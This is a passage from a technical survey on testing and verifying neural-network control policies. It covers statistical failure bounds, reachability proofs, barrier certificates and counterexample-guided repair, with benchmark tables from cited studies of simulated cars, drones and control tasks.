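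### A neural controller with 1,000 clean runs

Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, trained neural networks to steer a simulated car past three obstacles into a target area. They tested three starting regions, with 1,000 runs for each, using random starting states and disturbances. Their score added up how far the car strayed outside a chain of safe boxes, so zero was perfect.

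All 3,000 runs scored zero. By the conformal argument, a new run in each case also scores zero with probability at least 99.9 per cent. For one of the cases, enlarging the starting region by 10, 20 and 30 per cent again produced no violations in 1,000 runs at each size.

With 95 per cent confidence, the zero-failure formula limits the controller's failure probability to 0.3 per cent after 1,000 runs without a failure. The test therefore supports a satisfaction rate of at least 99.7 per cent, not 99.9 per cent. A controller that failed in 0.2 per cent of runs would still pass all 1,000 about 13 per cent of the time. Establishing 99.9 per cent with the same confidence would have taken 2,995 runs without a failure, or little more than a minute of computing at about 0.025 seconds per run.

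Every safe run scored zero, so the result does not show whether the car missed the obstacles by a metre or a centimetre. A robustness score would have given a lower limit on that distance from the same runs.

### Tail risk for learned driving policies

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, measured tail risk for policies trained by reinforcement learning. They reversed the sign of the score to make it a cost, so negative risks are good. The value at risk at the 90 per cent level is the smallest cost that at least 90 per cent of runs do not exceed. A value at risk of −0.09 means that at least 90 per cent of runs score 0.09 or more. The conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of runs.

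Both have to allow for the limited number of runs. For the value at risk, Cleaveland and colleagues read the sample at a slightly higher level than 90 per cent. The increase is

√( log(π²N² / 3δ) / 2N ),

where N is the number of runs and 1 − δ is the confidence. With 50,000 runs and 95 per cent confidence it is 0.016, so they use the 91.6 per cent level. A bound on the conditional value at risk also requires a known limit on the cost of a single run. Without one, a disaster too rare to appear in the sample could still dominate the average.

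Their main test used a model racing car that had to take a right-hand turn in a hallway without hitting the walls. A laser sensor measured the distance to the walls in 21 directions. The researchers trained six neural network policies with a simple simulation of this sensor, then tested them with two other versions. One lost five randomly chosen beams in each run, and the other was a neural network trained on recordings from a real sensor. Each policy made 50,000 runs with each version. The table shows three of the six policies, with the value at risk first and the conditional value at risk second.

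| Policy | Training sensor | Five lost beams | Sensor learned from recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.091, −0.080 | 0.111, 0.152 | 0.122, 0.167 |
| 4 | −0.091, −0.079 | 0.026, 0.106 | 0.106, 0.152 |
| 6 | −0.050, −0.044 | 0.030, 0.078 | 0.055, 0.103 |

All six policies had negative risks with the training sensor and positive risks with the other two. A positive value at the 91.6 per cent level means more than 8 per cent of the sampled runs broke the requirement. Policy 1 had the lowest risk in training conditions and the highest value at risk with the learned sensor. Policy 6 was second worst in training conditions but best with the learned sensor.

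Unlike value at risk, the tail average measures how bad the worst runs are. With lost beams, policy 4 had the lowest value at risk of all six policies, but its worst runs were worse than those of policy 6. With the learned sensor, policy 4's value at risk was about twice that of policy 6.

A negative value at risk at the 90 per cent level still allows up to one run in ten to fail. An engineer who can accept only one failure in 1,000 has to use the 99.9 per cent level, which needs far more data.

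Cleaveland and colleagues also tested four policies for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Whenever the vehicle left a specified range of distances from the pipe, it had to return within a set time. They ran each policy 5,000 times in a simplified model and 300 times in a detailed simulator. The policies with higher risk in the model also had higher risk in the simulator.

With only 300 runs, however, the formula above adds 0.16 to the level, which pushes it past 100 per cent and gives no usable bound on the value at risk. The argument behind the zero-failure bound needs far fewer runs. Since 0.9²⁹ is less than 0.05, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of runs score no lower than the worst of 29 random ones.

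### Part-X and the volume of failing inputs

Plain random sampling spends most of its runs on inputs that are clearly safe. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, use the scores to concentrate on the doubtful ones:

- Part-X simulates inputs from the whole input space and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of untried inputs and how uncertain each prediction is.
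- It labels a region safe if even a pessimistic estimate of its lowest score is above zero, and failing if even an optimistic estimate of its highest score is below zero.
- It splits the remaining regions, simulates more inputs in each part and fits a separate model there. Separate models cope better with scores that jump from one region to the next.
- At the end, it uses the models to estimate what share of the input space has negative scores.

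Part-X was the only tool in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition with results of this kind. Khandait and colleagues reused its 2025 results because the benchmarks had not changed, and published them without a detailed analysis. The competition's random sampling provides a rough check on these results. The table uses the fixed input format, in which Part-X could run up to 2,000 simulations in each of ten searches.

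| Requirement | Part-X searches that found a failure | Part-X 95% interval for the failing share | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed below 120 for 20 seconds (AT1) | 10 | 0 to 0.056% | no failure in 15,000 runs |
| Car: engine speed below 4,750 for 10 seconds | 10 | 11.6 to 27.7% | one failure per 19 runs |
| Car: speed below 35 for 4 seconds if engine speed stays below 3,000 | 10 | 5.8 to 19.4% | one failure per 157 runs |
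| Car: at least 2.5 seconds in second gear after each shift into it | 10 | 0 to 0 | one failure per 74 runs |
| Line of five cars: last gap must keep returning to 8 or more | 0 | 0 to 0 | no failure in 15,000 runs |

For AT1, both methods indicate that failures are very rare. None of the 15,000 random runs failed, so the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 0.02 per cent, which is lower than Part-X's bound and does not depend on a model of the scores.

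Other intervals look wrong. On the requirement that combines vehicle and engine speed, random sampling suggests a failing share of about 0.6 per cent, roughly a ninth of Part-X's lower limit. Part-X needed 154 simulations on average to find a first failure, but if 5.8 per cent of inputs failed, random sampling would need only about 17. On the second-gear requirement, Part-X estimated a failing share of zero although all ten of its searches had found a failure. It also estimated zero for the line of five cars, where ForeSee and CRLFal found violations.

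The accuracy of the intervals depends on the Gaussian processes used to compute them, and a smooth model can easily misjudge a score that jumps or a failing region that is very narrow. An interval of 0 to 0 therefore does not prove that the policy is safe.

Even a correct volume is not a failure rate in use. It equals the probability of failure only if every input is equally likely.

### When test conditions differ from use

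These bounds apply only to the distribution that produced the runs. The racing-car policies had negative risks in 50,000 runs with one sensor model but failed often with another. A larger sample from the first model would not have revealed those failures.

If the tester can put a bound on how much conditions in use differ from those in testing, a stricter threshold can make up for the difference. Suppose that no event is more than 2 percentage points more likely in use than in testing. If 3 per cent of test runs score below a threshold, at most 5 per cent of runs in use will. To keep to that 5 per cent limit with 99 calibration runs, the tester would set the threshold at the third-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a general form of this correction, which covers every distribution within a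 chosen f-divergence of the calibration data. The f-divergences are a family of measures of how much two distributions differ.

Hsu and Tsukamoto describe another option, which gives calibration runs more weight the more they resemble the expected conditions. The guarantee weakens as the remaining difference between the distributions grows.

Both corrections need information that the test runs alone can't supply. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* that the first kind requires the exact size of the allowed difference. The weighted methods usually rely on estimated probability ratios, and errors in these estimates can reduce coverage.

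Cleaveland and colleagues compare trajectories instead. If the trajectories of two systems with the same random disturbances never differ by more than Δ, the risk of one system exceeds that of the other by at most Δ. They also prove a version in which the gap is random and its risk replaces Δ. This version requires that the risk of a sum never exceed the sum of the risks, which is true of the conditional value at risk but not always of the value at risk.

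They tested it with 5,000 pairs of racing-car runs. Both runs in a pair started from the same conditions, but one had lost beams and the other used the learned sensor. For policy 6, the bound on the conditional value at risk was 1.63, while direct testing gave 0.10. The bound held, but it was too loose to show whether the policy was acceptable. Computing it also required runs with the second sensor, which the researchers could have scored directly.

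Direct testing is usually better when runs under real conditions are practical. If 299 such runs produce no failures, the 1 per cent bound applies without any assumption about how the simulator differs from reality.

### When retraining changes the runs

A new policy visits different states, so a bound for the old policy does not apply to it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example in which relying on the old bound turns a safe system into an unsafe one. The state is a single number x that starts between 0 and 1 and must not become negative. In the engineer's model, positive actions raise x, but in reality they lower it.

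The original policy always takes the action −0.3, which raises x, so every run is safe. The engineer records the model's largest error in each run and uses the 90 per cent quantile, about 1.34, as a safety allowance. A new controller then uses the model and this allowance to try to keep x positive. Because of the allowance, it takes strongly positive actions, which drive x below zero in every run. The allowance covers none of the runs under the new controller, although it covered 90 per cent of them under the old policy.

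The simplest remedy is to stop changing the policy and draw new runs. This works well in a simulator, but on a real road the new policy has to be safe from its first run. For such cases, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate how much a given change in the policy can increase the error and add that amount to the threshold. The calculation multiplies the largest change in any action by a constant that grows exponentially with the length of the run, so the threshold may be far too cautious for long runs.

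An earlier study by Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, tested the idea on a simulated car and pedestrian. The pedestrian moved away from the car, a reaction that the car's prediction ignored. The car kept clear of a zone around the predicted path, meant to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90 per cent of runs. After each policy update, the researchers made 1,000 new runs and reset the zone's radius to about the 94th percentile of the prediction errors. With that radius, the 90 per cent claim holds with 95 per cent confidence for the calibration set actually drawn.

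When the new radius was used for the next policy without an extra allowance, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed inside the zone fell to almost zero in the early updates, then recovered once the policy stopped changing much. With the allowance, the share stayed at or above the 90 per cent target throughout, and the radius settled at about 0.78 metres. These shares measure how often the prediction held, not how often collisions were avoided, since a pedestrian can leave the zone without being hit.

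A second test, with one controlled drone among five others, did not show the same failure. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions, so changes in the controlled drone's policy barely affected them. No method caused a collision in the 100 evaluation runs after each update, but 100 runs without a collision only bound the collision probability at about 3 per cent.

### When failures are very rare

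Plain sampling becomes impractical for very low failure rates. For the CartPole policy that failed from 12 of 100 million starting states, it would take about 25 million random runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous conditions more common in the test and correcting the estimate for this afterwards. Suppose strong gusts occur in one run in 10,000 and the robot fails in 30 per cent of those runs and in no others, so its overall failure probability is 0.003 per cent. A thousand ordinary runs would probably show no failure. The tester therefore puts strong gusts in half of the runs and gives each failure in a gust a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, the ratio of the gusts' real frequency to their test frequency. With 150 failures in 1,000 runs, the estimate is 150 × 0.0002/1,000, which equals the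 true 0.003 per cent. Its standard error is about 8 per cent of the estimate.

The estimate can be much too low if the robot fails in a way the tester did not expect. If it also fails in one calm run in 10,000, its true failure probability is 0.013 per cent, more than four times the estimate. The test includes only 500 calm runs, so it has a 95 per cent chance of missing these failures, and the standard error will still be small if it does.

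Splitting methods use the score to find dangerous conditions. They break a rare failure into stages, such as scoring below 0.5, then below 0.2, then below zero, which counts as failure. At each stage, the method starts new runs from those that reached the previous threshold. If one run in ten reaches each new threshold, the failure probability is one in 1,000, and the tester can estimate the probability for each stage from a moderate number of runs. Like a guided search, splitting can miss isolated failures.

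### Why searched trajectories do not count as random ones

The zero-failure formula assumes independent draws from the distribution in question, but a falsifier chooses each input based on earlier scores. A falsifier that runs 1,500 simulations without finding a failure has therefore not shown that the failure rate is below 0.2 per cent. If the search gets stuck in a local minimum, it may try almost the same input a thousand times. Pedrielli and colleagues attribute the problem to selective sampling of the input space, which is also what makes these searches fast.

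The number of failures a search finds depends on how well it searches, so it does not give the policy's failure rate. Synthify found an average of 330 violations per system in ten minutes, but a policy that almost never fails in use could produce the same number.

A tester can still combine the two methods by keeping their runs separate. For example, if the first 100 inputs that ConBO-LS samples are independent random draws and none fails, the tester can put an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the failure probability. The 1,400 guided simulations that follow may find a counterexample, but they don't lower this bound if they find none.

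## Proofs that cover every starting state

A proof of safety has to rule out the rare failures that sampling can miss. It must establish a lower bound L on the score of every run, from any allowed starting state and under any allowed disturbances. If L is zero or higher, the policy is safe, except that L must be above zero for STL formulas that contain "not". A negative L doesn't show whether the policy is safe, because the true lowest score may be well above L.

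The program α,β-CROWN proves a lower bound on a function that contains neural networks over a whole range of inputs, and a bound above zero certifies the requirement for all of them (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026, *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*). If it reaches its time limit without a proof or a counterexample, it returns "unknown".

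### One decision and a whole run

Checking a single decision of a network is already hard. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) cites a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether any permitted input to such a network leads to a given set of outputs. No known algorithm solves every such problem quickly, although current tools handle many large networks.

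In a control loop, a 50-step run contains 50 copies of the network and 50 copies of the equations of motion, each feeding into the next. Disturbances add unknowns. If wind can shift each of six quantities at every step, the run depends on 300 numbers as well as the starting state. Loose bounds at one step also widen the range of inputs at the next.

### A safe policy with a negative lower bound

Suppose a robot starts between 0 and 2 metres to the right of a mark, and a wall stands 0.6 metres to the left of the mark. At each step the policy moves the robot halfway to the mark, so its position changes from x to x/2. The score is the robot's smallest distance from the wall, where the distance at position x is x + 0.6. The robot never crosses the mark, so no run scores below 0.6.

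A simple verifier first calculates that, from positions between 0 and 2, the policy moves the robot between 0 and 1 metre to the left. It then combines the ranges of positions and moves to get a next position between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range contains every position the robot can reach, but also some it cannot, because only a robot at 2 moves a full metre and a robot at 0 does not move at all. The lower bound on the score is −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, so the proof fails.

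Splitting the starting set in two solves the problem for this step. From positions between 0 and 1, the robot moves at most 0.5 metres and ends between −0.5 and 1. From positions between 1 and 2, it moves at least 0.5 metres and ends between 0 and 1.5. The lower bound is now −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, which proves the first step is safe.

Longer runs need many more pieces. The true range of positions halves at each step, but the calculated range grows by a factor of 1.5. A proof for two steps takes four equal pieces, and one for 20 steps takes about 5,500. If the robot moved the same way along two axes, the 20-step proof would take about 30 million.

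A verifier can avoid this growth by tracking how the action depends on the position. Since x − x/2 is x/2, the next position lies between 0 and 1, and the lower bound is 0.6 without any splitting. Neural networks are more complex, so most tools approximate the dependence and split where the approximation is too loose.

### Enclosing the reachable states

Reachability analysis applies the same idea to a whole run:

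- It encloses the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
- It bounds the actions that the network can take from states in the shape.
- It applies the equations of motion, with every allowed disturbance, and encloses the results in a new shape.
- It repeats this up to the horizon, then calculates the lowest margin in each shape and combines these margins according to the formula.

The lower bound on the score is the smallest of the margins for "always" and the largest for "eventually". The bound for "eventually" can be far too low. If the runs from half of the starting states are in the goal only at step 9 and the others only at step 10, the lowest margin is negative at both steps, although every run succeeds. Splitting the starting set helps here too, because each part then needs only one step at which all its runs are in the goal.

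The shape also matters. If the motion turns a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area, and the excess carries over to the next step. Some tools therefore use zonotopes, which can have slanted sides, or Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an error interval.

Most tools calculate forwards from the starting states. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines this with backward analysis, which finds the earlier states that could lead to a given set. Backward methods have so far been harder to scale.

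### Turning the run and the formula into one function

Another approach is to express the entire score as one function of the starting state. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, do this for any STL formula with a limited horizon and linear conditions. Their method uses the fact that ReLU units can calculate a minimum exactly:

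min { x, y } = ½ [ ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x) ]

A similar formula gives the maximum. To find the minimum of many margins, the method takes the smaller of each pair, then repeats this on the results until one value remains. A minimum over 200 steps takes eight rounds.

Hashemi and colleagues link one copy of the controller and one copy of the environment model for each step, then add the network that calculates the score. Together these form a single large network that takes the starting state as input and outputs the STL score. If the controller uses ReLU units and the environment model is linear or also a ReLU network, an exact method can calculate the full range of scores. If the calculation finishes, the answer is never "unknown".

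For other networks, they bound how quickly the score can change with the starting state. If the score changes by at most 4 for each unit of change in the start, a run that scores 0.2 proves that every start within 0.05 is safe. Enough such runs can cover the whole starting set and prove that all of it is safe. But if six quantities describe the starting state, testing ten values of each takes a million runs.

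α,β-CROWN can handle larger problems because it uses approximate bounds and refines them only where necessary. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe its usual procedure:

- It searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one.
- Otherwise, it places a straight line above and below each nonlinear function in the calculation and combines these lines into a lower bound on the whole function.
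- If the bound is not above zero, it splits the input range and repeats the calculation on each part, a method known as branch and bound. It succeeds once every part has a bound above zero.

Splitting helps because the lines fit more closely over a smaller range. If the input to a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75 at zero, where the true output is 0. If the input is always positive or always negative, the lines match the unit exactly. The program can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

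The program proves the two sides of an "and" separately. For an "or", it only has to prove one side on each part of the input range, and that side can vary from part to part.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate makes it unnecessary to follow a run through time. It is a function h of the state, and the states where h is zero or higher form a set that the system can never leave. This makes h a satisfaction function of that set. For discrete steps, a sufficient condition is that, for some number a between 0 and 1,

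h(next state) ≥ (1 − a) · h(state) whenever h(state) ≥ 0.

Since h keeps at least a fixed fraction of its value at each step, it can shrink but never become negative. Li and colleagues give the continuous-time version, in which h may fall no faster than a constant times h.

In the wall example, h(x) = x + 0.6 works. After one step, the value of h is x/2 + 0.6, which is always more than half of x + 0.6. This inequality proves that the robot never hits the wall from any starting position to the right of it, not only from those between 0 and 2.

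The satisfaction function of the safe set often fails as a barrier, because a robot can be clear of a wall but moving too fast to stop. If the robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, a better candidate h is its distance from the wall minus its braking distance, which is v²/2 at speed v. The set where h is non-negative excludes states where the robot can't stop in time. To prove safety, this set must contain all the starting states and no unsafe ones.

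Finding h is the hard part, and failing to find one does not mean the policy is unsafe. Researchers often train a second neural network to represent h and then verify it. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses straight-line bounds for the verification. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) also uses α,β-CROWN to find sets that an AI-controlled system provably never leaves.

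Barriers prove that a system stays safe, but not that it reaches a goal. To prove that it approaches the goal, engineers can use a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. If the function's value falls by at least 10 per cent at every step, it is below 1 per cent of its starting value after 44 steps.

### What closed-loop tools can prove

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, tested their verifier CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for neural control systems. Each problem required a system to reach a goal, avoid unsafe states, or both. Random sampling indicated that four of the specifications do not hold and so cannot be proved. The table shows how long each tool took to prove each of the other eight. CORA is an established reachability tool, and OvertPoly encodes the network and the equations of motion as a mixed-integer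 linear program.

| Problem | Quantities in the state | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s | 12.0 s |
| Oscillating cart (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 562 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s | 3,941 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | no proof | not supported |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s | not supported |
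| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s | not supported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no proof | no proof | not supported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof | not supported |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications, and none of the five other tools proved either of the remaining two. The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty, since the docking problem was harder than the cruise control problem but has only four variables. Cruise control has six and took half a second. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and navigation problems, probably because the motion rotates the set of reachable states, which CLIPPER encloses in axis-aligned boxes.

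CLIPPER gets much of its speed from using the same kind of straight-line bounds for both the network and the equations of motion, which preserves the links between them across time steps. It can also split the set of states midway through a run. In a test on two problems with 96 pieces each, doing so made the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter than splitting only the starting set, and took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

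These runs are short, and the systems have few state variables. The CartPole policies discussed at the beginning had to stay safe for 200 steps, four times the longest horizon in the table.

### Combining a proof with statistics about a sensor

None of these methods works directly on a policy that uses camera images, because there is no exact formula for how an image depends on the state. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, December 2025) replaces the camera with a model in which the controller receives the true value of a quantity, such as the car's position, plus an unknown error that has a statistical bound.

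Geng and colleagues first record the errors in many runs, divide the state space into regions and use conformal prediction to set a limit on the error in each region. With seven regions, each limit can fail in about 0.7 per cent of runs, so all seven hold throughout at least 95 per cent of runs. Reachability analysis then encloses every state the system can reach while the errors stay within these limits. A new run therefore stays inside the enclosure with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

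Separate limits are useful because a sensor may be accurate in one place and poor in another. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, a neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images. With seven regions, the widths of the enclosures over 90 steps added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an earlier method whose limits depended on time. But the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48.

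In the second test, a model racing car with a laser sensor had to take a corner in 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. It could only steer fully left or fully right. Whenever the sensor error made both possible, the verifier had to follow two branches, so the number of branches grew quickly. Geng and colleagues limited the number by merging similar branches into one larger enclosure. With at most 25 branches, the analysis took 49 hours and guaranteed that the car stayed at least 9 centimetres from the walls. With 100 branches, it took 109 hours and guaranteed 21 centimetres. With 500, it took 336 hours and the guaranteed distance did not improve.

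The distance from the walls is a satisfaction function, so the result means that the score is at least 0.21 metres in at least 95 per cent of runs. Plain sampling can support a similar claim with much less work. After 59 random runs without a collision, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the collision rate is below 5 per cent.

The combined method has the advantage of separating the two sources of uncertainty. If the sensor errors stay within their limits, the proof covers every starting state, including those that would rarely come up in random runs. But like other conformal bounds, these limits apply only to the controller and conditions of the recorded runs.

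### What a proof does not cover

A proof applies to a model of the environment, and the real environment may differ. The earlier proof about the robot and the wall is correct, but it assumes a level floor. Suppose the floor slopes, so that the robot also slides 0.35 metres to the left at each step. A robot that starts at the mark is then 0.35 metres past it after one step, 0.525 after two and 0.6125 after three, by which point it has hit the wall.

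An engineer can allow for such errors by including them as disturbances up to a chosen size. The proof then covers every error within that limit, but the enclosures become larger and the proof is more likely to fail. The engineer also has to justify the limit with measurements.

Converting a continuous-time system to discrete time introduces an error. Akinwande and colleagues used the Euler method, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step. Their proofs cover the resulting discrete model, so a claim about the continuous system would also need a bound on the difference between the two.

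The specification can also be wrong. If x is the position of the robot's centre and the robot is 1.5 metres wide, it touches the wall while its score is still positive. No verifier can detect this, because the formula does not include the robot's width.

A reachability proof also covers only the steps up to its horizon. On the sloping floor, a two-step proof would succeed even though the robot hits the wall on the third step. Barrier certificates can remove this limit for some systems, but no method can do so for all of them. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* mentions earlier work that encoded two-counter machines, a simple type of computer, in systems controlled by decision trees. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will ever halt, so none can decide for every such control system whether it will ever reach a given state.

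### Proofs about parts and simplified versions

When proving a whole system safe is infeasible, a proof about one component can be enough if a separate argument connects it to the system's safety. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts with a conventional controller that plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at each step. The controller is designed to guarantee safety even if every action is wrong by up to a set amount. A neural network then learns to imitate the controller, because running the network is faster than solving the problem each time. If a verifier proves that the network's error never exceeds the set amount, the safety guarantee also holds when the network is in control, without any need to analyse the network over a whole run.

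Simplifying what the policy can observe also makes proofs easier. In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022) divide the state space into boxes and give the network only the box that contains the current state, so the network takes the same action everywhere in a box. This produces a finite-state model that a standard model checker can examine without a step limit. If the check fails, they divide the boxes involved into smaller ones and continue training. On six classic control tasks, the resulting policies were easier to verify than conventionally trained ones and earned competitive rewards.

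If branch and bound runs out of time, the proof still holds for the parts of the starting set it has already verified. An engineer can restrict the policy to those starting states or run a falsifier on the rest.

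## Repair experiments that use counterexamples to change a policy

A counterexample shows that a policy is unsafe and gives the developer a case to train on. Repair methods change a trained policy so that it no longer fails on known counterexamples but keeps most of its performance. Training a new policy from scratch usually takes more computation, and the new policy may have other faults.

### The repair loop

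Most repair methods alternate between two steps:

- They search for starting states or inputs with a negative score and add them to a list.
- They change the policy until every case on the list has a non-negative score, while keeping the reward as high as possible. Then they search again.

Old counterexamples stay on the list because a later change to the policy could bring back an old failure. If the last search uses a verifier and finds no counterexamples, the policy is safe. But the loop may never end, since each change to the policy can create new counterexamples.

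### SpecRepair

SpecRepair applies this loop to networks that turn a single input into an output, such as the ACAS Xu networks. Its satisfaction function is negative exactly when an output breaks the specification, and Bauer-Marquart and colleagues use it both to find counterexamples and to remove them.

An optimiser looks for the input with the lowest value. It could stop at the first negative value, but Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that the worst violations led to more successful repairs. SpecRepair then resumes training with a penalty for each counterexample:

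new loss = original loss + μ₁ · max { 0, −c₁ } + μ₂ · max { 0, −c₂ } + …

Here c₁ is the value of the satisfaction function at the first counterexample and μ₁ is the weight of its penalty. The penalty is zero when c₁ is non-negative. Each weight starts at 1 and doubles after every round of training that does not remove its counterexample.

Suppose the output y₁ must not exceed 1,500 but is 1,503 for some input. The satisfaction function is then −3 and the penalty is 3. If lowering y₁ by one unit raises the original loss by 5, removing the violation raises the total loss when the penalty's weight is 1, 2 or 4, but lowers it when the weight is 8.

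When the optimiser finds no more counterexamples, a verifier checks the network. If the verifier finds one, training resumes. The verifier is slow, but SpecRepair typically needs it only once.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested SpecRepair and three other methods on 36 ACAS Xu repair cases, allowing three hours per case. The original training data is not public, so they measured how often the repaired network gave the same advice as the original network on random inputs.

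| Method | Cases repaired | Same advice as before (median) | Running time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – | 10,832 s |

nRepair, which sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network, repaired one more case than SpecRepair and was much faster. But it changed the advice for about one input in eight, compared with one in 200 for SpecRepair. Of SpecRepair's eight unsuccessful cases, six ran out of time and two ended with the verifier undecided.

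### When the loop is certain to end

More time might not have helped in those six cases, because nobody had proved that the loop ends for networks like these. In 2023, Boetius and colleagues proved that it ends for linear models with linear specifications, provided the search always returns the worst counterexample. For such models, the worst counterexample lies at a corner of the permitted input region. Every corner found stays on the list, so no corner can come up twice. With five inputs that each have a lower and an upper limit, the region has 32 corners, so the loop ends after at most 32 counterexamples.

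A similar argument works for a single ReLU neuron, because its output is monotonic in each input. In a larger network, the worst counterexample can lie anywhere in the input region and can move whenever the weights change. Boetius and colleagues constructed a network with an unbounded input region for which the counterexamples tend to infinity and the loop never ends. They could neither prove nor rule out that the loop ends for neural networks with bounded inputs, which include ACAS Xu.

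The repair loop can run forever, even on a very simple model, if the verifier returns any counterexample instead of the worst one. In one example, the model computes θ − x, where x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the result must not be negative, so θ must be at least 1. Repair starts at θ = 0 and always chooses the smallest θ that removes the known counterexamples. If the verifier returns the worst case, x = 1, repair sets θ to 1 and finishes. But a verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds could return 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, always staying below 1/2. Each repair would raise θ just enough to remove the latest counterexample, so θ would never reach 1.

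Their experiments did not show this problem. On ACAS Xu and a network that recognises handwritten digits, searching for the worst counterexample often reduced the number of repair steps. But each search took longer, so repair was usually faster with a verifier that stopped early. Running a fast falsifier first and the verifier afterwards saved more time on the digit network.

### Why policies are harder to repair

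Checking a changed policy against a known counterexample means simulating a whole run, and training may need thousands of such checks.

Another problem is that the derivatives SpecRepair uses to work out how each weight affects the score can become very large over a long run. In a run of 200 steps, changing a weight alters every action, and each altered action changes the states that follow. If every step magnifies a deviation by 10 per cent, a small change at the start is about 117 times as large after 50 steps and 190 million times as large after 200. Derivatives that large, known as exploding gradients, make training unstable.

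Boetius and Leue proposed avoiding both problems with a safety critic, which learns to predict V(s), the lowest score on the policy's run from state s. The critic is trained on recorded runs, including the unsafe ones that prompted the repair. Training the policy can then use the critic's prediction instead of simulating each run and differentiating through it.

The method depends on the critic recognising the failures. Suppose a robot passes a person at 0.2 metres when it should keep half a metre away, so V is −0.3 for that starting state. If the critic predicts +0.1, the constraint already appears to hold and training leaves the policy as it is. Boetius and Leue therefore repair the critic and the policy together:

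- They train the critic with the constraint that its prediction must be negative for every counterexample from which the current policy fails.
- They train the policy to earn as much reward as possible while the critic's prediction is non-negative for every counterexample on the list.
- They simulate the counterexamples with the new policy. If any still fails, they repeat both steps. Otherwise, they search for new counterexamples.

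This inner loop can cycle between the same failures. For example, a robot may hit an obstacle because it steers left. The critic learns that steering left is unsafe, so the policy switches to steering right and hits a wall. The critic then trains on the new failure and may forget the old one, in which case the policy can return to steering left. Boetius and Leue address this by keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data.

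The paper defines the critic as a function of the state alone. A change in the policy can alter the critic's prediction only if the critic also receives some information about the policy, such as its chosen action, so whoever implements the method would have to add this input. The paper contains no experiments, and the repair studies of 2025 and 2026 use other methods, so it still seems unclear how well a learned critic works in this loop.

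### Refining a policy near its failures

In *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021) use Bayesian optimisation to find runs that break a safety requirement. They then train a second policy, starting just before the first violation in each failing run, with a reward that includes the safety score so that it learns to avoid the violation. They adjust the original policy towards the second policy's actions along those runs.

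They chose not to let the second policy take over whenever a violation was near, because such interventions could lower the reward and would stop the original policy from learning to avoid violations on its own.

The experiments covered four standard tasks, with at most 200 runs per search. The table shows how many failures the search found in the original policy, in three policies trained from scratch and in the refined policy. The numbers for the original policy are averages over 20 searches.

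| Task | Original | Penalty for violations | Trained only on failures | Trained on failures and ordinary runs | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 174 | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 80 | 89 | 102 | 0 | 89 |
| Walking robot | 41 | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 41 | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

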